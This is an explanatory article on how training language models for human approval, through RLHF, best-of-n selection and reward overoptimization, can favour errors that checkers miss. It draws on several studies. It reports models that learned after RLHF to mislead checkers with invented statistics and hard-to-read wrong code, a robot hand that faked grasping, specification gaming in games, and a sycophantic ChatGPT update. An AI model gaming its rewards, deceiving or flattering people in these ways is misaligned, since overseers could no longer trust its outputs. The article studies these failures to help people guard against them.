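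Claude 2 assigned 76% of the misconceptions a less than 1% probability of being true. As with GPT-4, the model already contained the information needed to reject most of these myths. The researchers acknowledge that some of the claims at the hardest levels may be true.

The reward model used to train Claude 2 had similar difficulties. It rated a persuasive false answer above a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right", 95% of the time. It usually rated a correction with an explanation above the false answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it still rated the false answer higher 45% of the time.

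Finally, the researchers instructed an older model to defend each misconception and sampled 4,096 answers from it. Some answers refuted the misconception anyway. A judge that always picked a refutation when one was available would have left about 25% of the hardest misconceptions endorsed, while the Claude 2 reward model left about 75% endorsed.

The ideal judge's 25% were cases in which none of the 4,096 answers refuted the misconception. At least one answer did in the other 75%, but the reward model picked a refutation for only about 25% of the hardest misconceptions, or roughly a third of the cases in which it could have. It picked fewer false answers than a random draw would have, but it could have avoided many more.

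These results don't measure how well people detect copied errors. The researchers told the model that wrote the false answers to deceive people subtly, then chose the one of its 4,096 attempts that another reward model scored highest. Crowd-workers compared that answer with a correction that hadn't been selected this way. An imitator's paragraph about antibiotics would be more like an ordinary web article. It may be persuasive too, but nobody would have picked it from thousands of others for its effect on readers.

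## How does passing a review differ from being optimized for approval?

In Sharma and colleagues' experiment, a reward model had scored each of the false answers above thousands of alternatives. A magazine article usually only needs an editor's approval. Human judgment shapes both processes, but selecting the highest-scoring of many candidates can favour a particular error far more strongly than a review can.

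### What a review can do

Suppose that drafts contain a statement *x* with probability P(*x*), and that a reviewer either passes or rejects each statement. Bayes' rule gives the probability of *x* among the statements she passes:

P(*x* | pass) = P(pass | *x*) × P(*x*) / P(pass)

Since P(pass | *x*) can't exceed 1, the review can make *x* at most 1/P(pass) times as common as it was in the drafts. This limit holds however the reviewer decides what to pass. Even a reviewer who wanted to spread a falsehood could only pass it every time and reject other statements.

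In the running example, 100,000 statements contain 10,000 visible errors and 100 hidden ones. After three reviews, 90,010 statements remain, so the share of any kind of statement can grow by a factor of at most 1.11. Hidden errors always pass, so their share grows by this maximum, from 0.10% to 0.11%.

The stricter a review is, the more it can raise the share of one kind of paper. A journal that prints one submission in twenty could make a kind of paper twenty times as common among the papers it prints as among its submissions, but only by printing every paper of that kind. A hidden error gives a paper no such advantage because reviewers don't notice it, so the paper's chances depend on everything else in it.

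The limit doesn't cover editors who rewrite statements, since they can add errors of their own.

### What best-of-n can do

An output can win best-of-n only if it is among the *n* candidates. If each draw produces it with probability *p*, the chance that it appears among them is at most *n* × *p*, so best-of-n can make it up to *n* times as common.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability that best-of-*n* selects a given output when no two outputs have the same rating. If *F* is the chance that a single draw scores no higher than that output, and *G* is the chance that it scores lower, the probability is *F*ⁿ − *G*ⁿ. For the highest-rated output, *F* is 1 and *G* is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the chance of getting that output in a single draw, so the probability is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

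This formula also gives the chance of picking any hidden error, if the checker rates all hidden errors above everything else. With *p* = 0.001 and 1,000 candidates, it comes to 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%.

That result depends on a strong assumption. A checker accepts a hidden error as correct by definition, but she doesn't necessarily prefer it to a correct statement. The table shows how often best-of-n picks a hidden error under three assumptions about her ratings. In all three, she rates visible errors lowest.

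| Candidates | Hidden errors rated above correct statements | Rated the same | Rated below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.11% | almost never |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.11% | almost never |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.11% | almost never |

If the checker rates hidden errors and correct statements the same, and ties are broken at random, best-of-n has the same effect as a review. It removes the visible errors and leaves the hidden ones at 0.11%, even with a thousand candidates. If she rates correct statements higher than hidden errors, best-of-n removes the hidden errors too, although she couldn't have identified any of them as wrong.

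Real ratings of hidden errors and correct statements overlap. Suppose both follow bell curves of the same width, but hidden errors score one standard deviation higher on average. Best-of-1,000 then picks a hidden error a little under 2% of the time, which is far more than 0.11% but far less than 63%. If hidden errors score one standard deviation lower, it picks one about 0.003% of the time. Even with the same average rating, hidden errors could be picked more than their share of the time if their ratings varied more, because only the top score counts.

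Much of the danger comes from how the checker ranks outputs she already accepts as correct. RLHF raters rank such outputs whenever they choose between two answers in which they see no mistake.

The effect is largest for rare errors. Best-of-1,000 can raise an error's frequency from 0.1% to 63%, but a myth that already appears in 60% of an imitator's answers can't double. Imitation therefore has less of an advantage over optimizing for approval when a myth is widespread.

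By one measure, developers can get most of the benefit of best-of-n with few candidates. Beirami and colleagues show that the chosen output beats a single draw at most *n*/(*n* + 1) of the time, which is 91% for ten candidates and 99.9% for a thousand. Going from ten to a thousand raises this limit by nine percentage points but can make a rare error a hundred times more common.

### Errors that no person would have written

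Best-of-*n* can't make a perfect imitator write something that its demonstrators never would, because a text with zero probability won't appear however many samples are drawn. But real imitators give tiny probabilities to a vast number of texts that nobody would write. Thousands of draws will turn up some of them, and the ratings then determine which ones users see.

Reinforcement learning can go further than best-of-n because it adjusts the model slightly, rates new outputs from the adjusted model, and adjusts it again. After many steps, the model may often produce something that the original imitator would have written once in a billion attempts. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes best-of-n as a search close to the starting model, whereas each step of reinforcement learning starts from where the last one ended.

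A robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. Nobody asked to demonstrate picking up a ball would do this. The error was hidden from the people watching, and the hand learned it without copying a demonstrator.

In the article about winter health, an imitator might recommend antibiotics as vaguely as human authors usually do. A system optimized for approval might learn to support the advice with an invented trial of 2,140 patients, because raters trust precise figures. Some human authors do invent studies, but training for approval could reward the invention even if no human author had ever done this.

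Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues argue in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that this problem gets worse as systems become more capable. Developers want a system that finds solutions they wouldn't have thought of, but the same ability helps it find exploits. If a system that learns to play video games for points finds a glitch that gives a very high score, it will use the glitch and ignore the rest of the game. A more capable imitator should instead copy its demonstrators more closely, including their mistakes.

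### When a better checker takes over

A better checker also affects imitation and approval optimization differently. Suppose a pharmacist who can recognise 80 of the 100 hidden errors replaces the original checker.

A system trained to imitate the drafts still makes all 100 errors at the same rate as before, because neither checker was involved in its training. The pharmacist catches 80 of them, including many that were previously hidden, and misses 20.

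Now suppose the developers use best-of-1,000 with the pharmacist's ratings, and she too rates the errors she can't see above everything else. Those errors make up 0.02% of the drafts, and the system picks one about 18% of the time. This is much better than the 63% under the old checker. But the pharmacist accepts every error the system now makes, so she can't tell that nearly a fifth of its answers are wrong. If the developers raise the number of candidates to 10,000, the error rate rises to 86%, which is worse than before she arrived.

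The comparison is slightly unfair to approval optimization, because these errors come from retraining or reselecting against the new checker. If the developers left the old system alone, the pharmacist could catch about 80% of its hidden errors, as she could with the imitator. Any checker has this advantage if the developers have kept their opinions out of training. Developers can preserve it by training on one group's ratings and auditing the result with another group.

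An audit of this kind loses some of its value when developers act on the results. If they try twenty versions of a system and release the one the auditor likes best, they are doing best-of-20 selection on whole systems. This can make a defect she can't see up to twenty times as likely in the released system. It is still much weaker selection than training that uses her ratings at every step.

Developers could also use the pharmacist to clean the imitator's training text. She would remove the errors she recognises, and the 20 she misses would become only slightly more common, by a factor of 1/P(pass).

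### Text that has already competed for approval

The limit of 1.11 in the example applies to three lenient reviews, but some published text has been through much stronger selection. Suppose an advertising agency tests twenty slogans, keeps the one customers like best, and writes twenty variations on it for the next test. If each round can make some feature of a slogan up to twenty times as common, five rounds can make it up to 20⁵, or 3.2 million, times as common. The copywriters also invent new wording each round, so the slogans can end up far from the first drafts, as a model's outputs can end up far from its original ones in reinforcement learning.

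Winning slogans have been selected for approval, and some propagandists refine their text by watching how audiences respond. An imitator of such text inherits the results of this selection, so imitation offers little protection from the text's hidden errors.

Popular myths can go through a similar process without anyone running it, even if each listener has only a slight preference for the myth. If people repeat a myth 20% more often than the correct version at each retelling, then after 25 retellings the ratio of the myth to the correct version will have grown about 95-fold.

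Large studies of social media have found that false stories often spread better than true ones. *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) followed about 126,000 fact-checked stories shared on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. People were 70% more likely to share the false stories than the true ones, and true stories took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (Juul and Ugander, 2021) found that true and false stories that reached similar numbers of people had spread in much the same pattern. This suggests that each reader was simply somewhat more likely to pass on a false story, as in the retelling example.

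It is less clear that false stories spread because they are persuasive. Vosoughi and colleagues found that false stories were more novel than true ones, and that replies to them expressed more surprise and disgust but less trust. In *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, Pennycook and colleagues (2021) asked some people whether headlines were accurate and others whether they would share them. About 37% would consider sharing false headlines that suited their politics, but only about 18% rated such headlines as accurate.

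Popularity therefore selects for whatever people enjoy passing on, and a checker asked whether it was true would reject much of it. Selecting for popularity thus leads to hidden errors less directly than selecting for how correct an answer seems. The exceptions are claims that people both like to repeat and believe, such as the advice about antibiotics. Developers also commonly delete duplicate pages before training, which reduces the effect of popularity, though less so for myths that people retell in their own words.

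### Imitating only the best-rated text

Developers sometimes score their training text and keep only the highest-scoring part. This lies between imitation and approval optimization, because the system still learns only from text that people wrote, but that text has been selected by score. Keeping the top tenth works like a review with a 10% pass rate, so it can make any kind of statement at most ten times as common. In the worst case, the scorer rates hidden errors highest, and hidden errors go from 0.1% of statements to 1%.

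That changes if the developers repeat the process with the model's own output. They can have the model write many answers, keep the best tenth, train the model to imitate those, and start again. Three rounds allow a thousandfold increase, the same limit as for best-of-1,000. According to Beirami and colleagues, Meta further trained Llama 2 on outputs chosen by best-of-n. A model trained this way still learns by imitation, but it imitates a system that searches for high ratings.

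### The penalty for departing from imitation

The penalty that keeps RLHF models close to imitation depends on how far they have moved from the imitator they started from, which developers call the reference model. Beirami and colleagues write the quantity to maximize as

average reward − β × KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the trained model differs from the reference model. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the trained model's probability of producing an output to the reference model's, averaged over the trained model's outputs. The setting β determines how heavily training penalizes this divergence.

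The model that does best under this rule multiplies the reference model's probability for each output by e^(reward/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose that hidden errors make up 0.1% of the reference model's output, and that each earns one more point of reward than any other output. With β at 1, hidden errors rise to 0.27% of output. With β at 0.2 they rise to 13%, and with β at 0.1 to 96%. A high β, meaning a strong penalty, keeps the model close to the human rate of hidden errors, but it also limits how much the model can improve in other ways.

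Researchers often calculate the KL divergence for best-of-n as log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is about 5.9 for a thousand candidates. Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula gives an upper bound and that the true value can be much lower. In their example, a model has two equally likely outputs. Drawing more candidates can at most double the probability of the better output, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.7.

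The KL divergence is an average, so it can be small even if a few outputs have become much more common. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) also gives upper bounds on Rényi divergences, which can put more weight on the largest increases. As that weight grows, the bound for best-of-n approaches log *n*, the logarithm of the largest factor by which any one output's probability can increase.

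The same problem arises when developers average KL divergence over questions. Suppose a trained model always makes a mistake about vitamin D that the reference model made once in a thousand answers. The KL divergence on those questions is about 6.9, but if only one question in a thousand is about vitamin D, they add just 0.007 to the average. Gao and colleagues warn that a very small but well-targeted change can alter a model's behaviour substantially while adding little KL divergence.

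### Optimizing too far

Gao and colleagues measured what happens when optimization against a reward model goes on too long. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores, which they called gold scores, as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers, then optimized language models against the smaller ones.

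At first the gold score rose along with the smaller model's score. Beyond a certain point it fell, although the smaller model's score kept rising. For best-of-n, the gain in gold score closely followed the formula

*d* × (*a* − *b* × *d*)

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, and *a* and *b* depend on the reward model. The gain peaks when *d* reaches *a*/2*b*, and at twice that distance nothing is left of it. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. In reinforcement learning the gold score also rose and then fell, but the curve had a different shape.

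Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the damage. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did hardly better than chance. In these experiments, the KL penalty was no better than stopping training early. At the same distance from the starting model, models trained with and without the penalty had about the same gold score. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings.

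The falling gold scores show that the smaller reward model gave high scores to answers that the large model, acting as the checker, would score low. They don't directly measure errors hidden from the checker. If the large model's scoring had reflected a misconception, answers that repeated it would have raised the gold score and counted as progress. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out cases where labellers choose an answer that only appears to be what they want.

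Developers often collect new ratings during training and use them to update the reward model. This corrects the model's errors in predicting raters' judgments, but not errors in the judgments themselves. Gao and colleagues estimate that, under simplifying assumptions, *k* rounds of updating raise the final gold score by an amount proportional to log *k*.

The smaller reward model in the experiment can also stand for a fallible checker, and the large one for the truth. By this analogy, some optimization for the checker's approval improves the answers, but too much makes them worse. This decline is not inevitable, because if a checker's rating is the true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves, choosing higher-rated answers always improves true quality on average. When the errors vary as much as the quality does, each extra point of rating brings, on average, half a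 point of true quality.

Gao and colleagues conclude that the decline must have another cause, mainly that reward models become less reliable on answers unlike those in their training data. For example, if longer answers were better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length stops being useful. Human checkers may also be less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of answer, but they didn't acquire their mistakes the way a small reward model does, so the analogy is loose.

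Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train the language model directly on people's choices between answers. The formula that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods well when GPT-4 judged the results.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured how far developers can safely optimize with a given number of comparisons. They treated a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and trained smaller ones on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. In their theory, the largest possible improvement grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so going from 600 to 300,000 raises it by only about 40%. They recommend letting the KL divergence grow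 with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, since going further risks overoptimization.

The measured peaks matched the theory closely, though a formula using the plain logarithm fitted almost as well. The researchers tested best-of-n and a simulated form of penalized reinforcement learning, but didn't train a language model against the rewards or use human ratings.

In one version, the simulated raters were inconsistent, and about a third of their choices went the other way. The pattern still held, although the fit was less close. Random mistakes cancel out over many comparisons, so this is reassuring about careless raters, but misconceptions that raters share don't cancel out.

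### Limiting selection by design

A KL penalty discourages large increases in an error but doesn't set a fixed limit on them. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, which does. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes it, a quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution, such as the things a person might do, and picks at random from a top fraction *q* instead of taking the action with the highest score.

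A quantilizer can make any action at most 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the base distribution. A review has the same limit, with P(pass) in place of *q*. The expected harm from mistakes the score doesn't capture therefore rises by at most the same factor. Picking from the top 10% can multiply that harm by ten, and picking from the top 1% can multiply it by a hundred. In the running example, if the checker rates hidden errors highest, these settings give hidden error rates of 1% and 10%.

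Taylor proved that no method with the same guaranteed limit on expected harm can achieve a higher expected score than a quantilizer. But she found that quantilizers do badly in repeated games, and when ordinary actions often have extremely good or bad results. Repetition can weaken the limit because the increases in probability multiply. If a quantilizer picks each of three sentences from the top tenth, each pick can make a particular sentence ten times as likely, so a particular sequence of three can become a thousand times as likely.

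In *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, Carey (2019) tested quantilization on three simulated tasks. In each, the system received a score that differed from what the designer wanted. One task was to make a one-legged robot hop forward, but the score measured how far it leaned. The system that maximized the score leaned forward and fell over. In a pinball game, the maximizing system trapped the ball between two bumpers and collected points indefinitely, which Carey counted as cheating.

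Carey ranked human demonstrations by the flawed score and trained quantilizers to imitate the best ones. The quantilizers did better than the maximizing systems on all three tasks. In the hopping task, imitating the top 1% of demonstrations did much better than plain imitation, which used all of them, and less selective quantilizers did about as well as plain imitation. On the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation.

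Carey's theoretical results are also mixed. A quantilizer offers the best guarantee when the score may overstate how good an action is but can't understate it by more than a fixed amount. When the score can be wrong by any amount in either direction, only plain imitation has a guarantee. Carey shows that a system that picks the single action with the best combination of score and similarity to the demonstrations can do arbitrarily badly.

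Even where the guarantee holds, it assumes that the demonstrations are good in the respects that the score leaves out. The checker can miss a mistake without much harm if the demonstrators seldom make it. Shared misconceptions break this assumption because demonstrators make them often and the checker doesn't penalize them. If 60% of the demonstrators recommend antibiotics for a cold and the checker prefers those answers, a system that picks from the top-scoring tenth of their answers will recommend antibiotics every time. This makes the mistake less than twice as common, which is well within the guarantee's tenfold limit.

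## When people check both, which errors do they miss more often?

If training a system for human approval favours errors that checkers can't see, people should miss more of its errors after that training than when it only imitated human demonstrators. A direct test would give the same people wrong outputs from both stages and count how many of each they accept. Few researchers have done this. The closest attempt compared language models before and after RLHF.

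### The same questions before and after RLHF

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) used two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story or article and wrote an argument for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem from APPS, a collection of programming exercises. The models first learned by imitating 531 answers with arguments and 2,148 programs.

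In the RLHF stage, automatic scores replaced human raters. For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models. They trained one for this task and the other on 38,716 general comparisons between pairs of answers. They scored each program using the two easiest tests for its problem, much as a hurried programmer might try only a couple of simple cases.

People then checked outputs from both stages without knowing which stage each came from. Thirty-five checkers, among them teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each argument, with the story in front of them. Ten checkers with experience of the programming language Python, most of them students, had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct judgments. Wen and colleagues had hired 45 people for the arguments and 20 for the programs, but dropped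 those who did badly or carelessly in a trial round, so the remaining checkers were probably better than average.

The table gives miss rates on items the model got wrong at both stages, so that the questions were equally hard. An output counted as accepted if the checker was more than 50% confident in it.

| Task | Missed after imitation | Missed after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
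| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The miss rate rose by at least half in all three cases. The share of the models' outputs that checkers approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the outputs hardly became more correct. A developer who looked only at approval would have thought the models were improving.

Between 71% and 90% of the checkers, depending on the setup, made more mistakes on outputs from after RLHF, so a few unusually gullible people don't explain the result. The checkers used the full three minutes on the arguments from both stages and spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540), so reduced effort doesn't explain it either. But one group had only ten checkers, and the increase in their errors was only just statistically significant.

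The question task was also very hard for the checkers. Random guessing would accept half of the wrong arguments, so 41.0% and 46.7% are only a little better than chance. After RLHF, the checkers accepted more than half.

### How the wrong outputs changed

At both stages, the question model made up evidence for its answers. After imitation alone, the evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and an argument might start in favor of one answer and end in favor of the other. After RLHF, the arguments were more consistent and their fallacies were subtler. In one case, the model invented economic statistics about free access to research, and a checker cited them as a reason for agreeing. Similarly, the imagined article cites a made-up trial to support its advice about antibiotics.

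The programs changed in a similar way. Checkers often looked first for code that would crash in unusual cases, for example by reading past the end of a list. The programs the model wrote after RLHF had fewer of these errors and were also harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer small, separate functions. Checkers therefore relied more on running tests, and some wrong programs passed all of the three to five tests a checker wrote, whereas the imitating model's wrong programs typically failed the first test.

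In one example, the checker found the error in the program written before RLHF, which passed 58.3% of the tests in APPS, but accepted the program written after RLHF, which passed 26.8%.

RLHF mostly replaced visible errors with less visible ones, as one would expect when training selects for approval. If it had only removed the errors that are easy to spot, as a review does, correct answers should have become more common, but they did not.

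To test whether reinforcement learning itself caused the problem, Wen and colleagues also trained models with a perfect reward, which depended only on whether the answer or program was correct. Correctness improved, and the miss rate rose much less. This training did not reward good explanations, so the arguments tended to be unconvincing and checkers often said they were unsure. Flaws in the original rewards therefore seem to account for most of the increase in missed errors.

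### Could the model have answered correctly?

The flaws may have been larger than those in ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the experiment's code cut each story to 482 tokens (words or parts of words) during training. GPT-4o judged that the shortened story was not enough to answer about 86–88% of the questions.

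The reward models scored each argument using only the question, the two possible answers and the argument itself. Without the story, they could reward an argument for sounding right but had no way to check whether it was. Training therefore rewarded the model much more for arguing well than for reading carefully.

Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, switched to a newer model that could read longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose during RLHF from roughly the level of guessing to about 70%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy barely improved, though it didn't fall as the reward rose. Access to the full story therefore made a large difference, but the model and the instructions probably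 mattered too.

They reran only the version with the general reward model and did no human study. They found that the software for the programming task had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code. But they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result, and they accept the general claim that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

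In reply, the original researchers defended the limited information as part of the design. They argued that people with a few minutes can't check a long article either, so a reward model without the article stands in for them. They also said that popular training software often cuts texts short, and that they had never instructed the model to deceive or rewarded it directly for deceiving. They accepted that people could disagree about where unintended deception begins. The critics had objected that the original paper didn't mention these choices, and that judges in earlier experiments without the story had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations.

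The human checkers had the story, which the reward models lacked, and still accepted more of the wrong arguments after RLHF. The critique doesn't change that result, but it casts doubt on how often developers would produce such an effect in practice. The original experiment shows what can happen when a rater can't tell true answers from false ones, while the corrected run suggests that a rater that can may push the model towards the truth.

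The miss rate in the corrected run is also unknown, because nobody checked the roughly 30% of answers that were still wrong. If people missed 70% of those errors, as they did in the original study, about 21% of all answers would be wrong and accepted, compared with about 23% for an imitator that is wrong half the time and has a miss rate of 47%. Better accuracy could thus make up for a higher miss rate, even though checkers would find the remaining errors much harder to spot.

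### Were any of these errors copied?

Even before RLHF had any influence, checkers missed 30–47% of the wrong outputs, which suggests that an imitator's mistakes are often not obvious.

However, these figures don't give the miss rate for copied errors. The model imitated correct programs, which contained few if any errors to copy. Its wrong programs came mostly from lack of ability.

The questions were about particular stories, so few of the wrong answers could have come from popular misconceptions. A model that had seen only the beginning of a story mostly had to guess. Chandna and colleagues found that the imitating model chose answer B 88.5% of the time, which also looks more like guessing than like a human misreading.

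The model may have copied its way of arguing, though. The arguments it imitated came from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), an experiment with hired debaters. In one part, an expert tried to persuade a judge and argued for the correct answer only half the time. If the model learned from such arguments, some of its demonstrators had been assigned to defend wrong answers. Like the imitator of advertising copywriters, it would have learned a style that people chose for its power to persuade. The starting miss rate for the questions could then be higher than for a model that imitated ordinary writing.

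Wen and colleagues therefore compared errors from lack of ability with errors that remained after optimization. Copied errors could be harder to spot than errors from lack of ability. A weak programmer's bugs often crash the program, whereas the bugs that Codex copied had typically taken people a long time to fix. If checkers missed 45% of copied bugs, the 47.9% rate for RLHF would no longer look much worse.

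Researchers could measure this with the same Java bugs. They could train one model to imitate the faulty projects and optimize a copy of it for approval, then have programmers check both models' code from places where both made errors. The programmers would need to do this without seeing the later fixes, which would reveal the errors.

### False claims by people and by models

Another approach is to compare human-written errors with model-written ones. A perfect copy of a human error is as hard to spot as the original, so the miss rate for human-written falsehoods also applies to an imitator's copies of them.

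Chen and Shu (2023), in *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?*, asked ten crowd-workers to label news articles as factual or nonfactual using only their own impressions. Some of the articles were false political stories written by people, and ChatGPT wrote the rest. The table shows miss rates, calculated from the published success rates.

| False article | Missed |
|---|---|
| Written by people | 59.3% |
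| Paraphrased by ChatGPT from false stories | 61.6% |
| Rewritten by ChatGPT to be "more convincing" | 75.8% |
| Expanded by ChatGPT from the opening sentences of false stories | 78.6% |
| Made up by ChatGPT when asked for a piece of news | 90.4% |

Paraphrasing made little difference, and four of the ten workers caught a larger share of the paraphrases than of the human articles. But nine missed more of the articles that ChatGPT had rewritten to be convincing, and all ten missed more of the expanded ones. These articles made much the same false claims as the human ones, which suggests that their style made them harder to catch.

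GPT-4 had similar trouble when it judged the political stories without reasoning step by step. It caught 48.6% of the human versions, 41.7% of the paraphrases, 34.8% of the convincing rewrites and 22.0% of the expanded versions.

People found made-up news the hardest to spot. An article may give a plausible name, date and quotation for an event that never happened. Readers who can't look anything up have little reason to doubt it, because it doesn't contradict any fact they know. The model had no real event to report, so it invented these details rather than copying errors from people.

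The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of approval optimization. ChatGPT's training included RLHF, but the researchers also told it to make some articles more convincing, and an imitator that could follow instructions might have done that too. The human stories may also have been unusually easy to catch, because fact-checkers had already identified them all as false.

Chen and Shu also list no true articles among those they showed the workers, so a worker who called everything false would have had a perfect score. The results may therefore partly reflect how suspicious each style made the workers, rather than how well they could tell true from false. They could have trusted ChatGPT's calm, tidy articles whether or not the claims were true.

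An experiment that did include true statements found a much smaller difference than those in the table of news articles. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, Spitale and colleagues asked 697 people in five countries to judge tweets by GPT-3 and by real Twitter users. People scored 0.92 at recognising false human tweets and 0.89 at recognising false GPT-3 tweets. If the scores are read as shares, people missed about 8% of the false human tweets and 11% of the false GPT-3 tweets. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

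### Newer studies with true and false news

Two studies from 2026 used JudgeGPT, a website where people rate how likely a short news text is to be true and, separately, how likely a human is to have written it. Both studies used texts from older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 2.

Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Interrupting the Chain*, analysed 2,438 judgments by 504 people. Participants correctly judged 75.1% of the false AI-written items, so they missed about a quarter. That is much better than the crowd-workers did with ChatGPT's articles. But participants also labelled about a third of the true AI-written items as fake, so some of their success came from general suspicion. The paper gives no separate figure for false texts by human authors, so it doesn't show which kind people miss more.

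Loth and colleagues' study does show how the same people's detection can vary with effort. Participants' accuracy on fake news fell from 71.2% for the first ten texts to 60.9% for texts 21 to 30. They judged a text's truth correctly 74.1% of the time when they took more than 34 seconds, and 67.3% when they were faster. The researchers treat both patterns as exploratory because their analysis didn't account for differences between participants or for people who stopped early. If the decline is real, people who rate answers all day may miss more errors in the afternoon than in the morning, and training on their ratings would then reward those errors.

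*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) found that ratings of how true texts seemed overlapped almost completely for human and machine authors. But about 98% of the texts came from machines. If participants saw them in that proportion, fewer than 50 of the 2,318 judgments concerned human writing, which is too few to detect a modest difference. The comparison also mixes true and false texts, so even a complete overlap wouldn't show that people miss false claims by both kinds of author equally often.

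The two papers differ on whether familiarity with fake news helps people judge texts. In *Can Humans Tell?*, people who said they were familiar with fake news judged the truth of texts somewhat better, with a correlation of 0.29. In *Interrupting the Chain*, familiarity made people more suspicious but had almost no relation to accuracy. Both used the same website, so small choices in the analysis may affect the result a good deal.

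### Bugs that somebody had already caught

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI made a different comparison in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), while developing CriticGPT, a model that writes reviews pointing out problems in code. They collected two sets of faulty programs. The first contained natural bugs in ChatGPT's answers that a human rater had noticed and explained. For the second, contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers. The contractors had access to an AI critic and were supposed to check that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts.

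People found the inserted bugs harder to catch than the natural ones. This doesn't show that models' mistakes are easier to see than human ones, because the researchers had selected the two sets in opposite ways. A person had already caught every natural bug once, while the contractors had tried to insert bugs that a checker might miss. The researchers didn't strictly enforce this loose requirement, but it still made the inserted bugs noticeably subtler.

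The inserted bugs are therefore closer to what approval optimization produces, even though people wrote them. The natural bugs can't clearly be called copied errors, because they came from a model already trained with RLHF. The set also leaves out natural bugs that no rater noticed, which matter most here.

McAleese and colleagues looked for such errors among ChatGPT training answers that a human rater had called "flawless". Most of these answers weren't about code. CriticGPT reviewed many of them, and people used its reviews to recheck the answers where it reported a problem. In 24% of those cases, they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a review, they gave a similarly low rating only 6% of the time.

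The two percentages are measured on different bases, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported something. But they fit the earlier finding that a second similar reviewer adds less than a different kind of check. They also show how answers containing errors can enter RLHF as good examples.

The contractors who reviewed code had a median of five years' experience with Python, spent a median of about fifty minutes on each review, and could run the code and consult manuals. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT still caught more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. The researchers attributed this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular subjects, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. The models also reported more problems that didn't exist.

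CriticGPT was trained mostly on inserted bugs, and it learned not to report many types of error that were rare among them. An AI checker trained on planted errors may therefore do worse on errors that nobody thought to plant.

In another experiment, contractors had twenty minutes to decide which of two solutions to a competition problem was correct, without running either. The researchers had sampled many ChatGPT solutions to each hard problem to find a correct one. No one had trained the model to fool these contractors, but with enough samples the researchers could assemble pairs that people struggled to tell apart. The AI critics didn't help significantly.

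### An update that users liked and then complained about

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because it made the model too agreeable. One cause was that OpenAI had given weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update*, this weakened the main reward signal, which had kept excessive agreeableness in check. ChatGPT's new memory feature made the effect stronger.

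OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* reports that the update's standard evaluations looked good before release, and that the small number of users who tried it in comparison tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, mostly because of its tone and style. OpenAI had no release test specifically for sycophancy. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, thought the company's biggest mistake was to trust the tests over the expert testers' impressions.

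Users noticed the flattery soon after the release, even though the ratings and comparison tests had not revealed it. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that by 29 April OpenAI had restored the earlier version for free users and expected to finish restoring it for paying users later that day.

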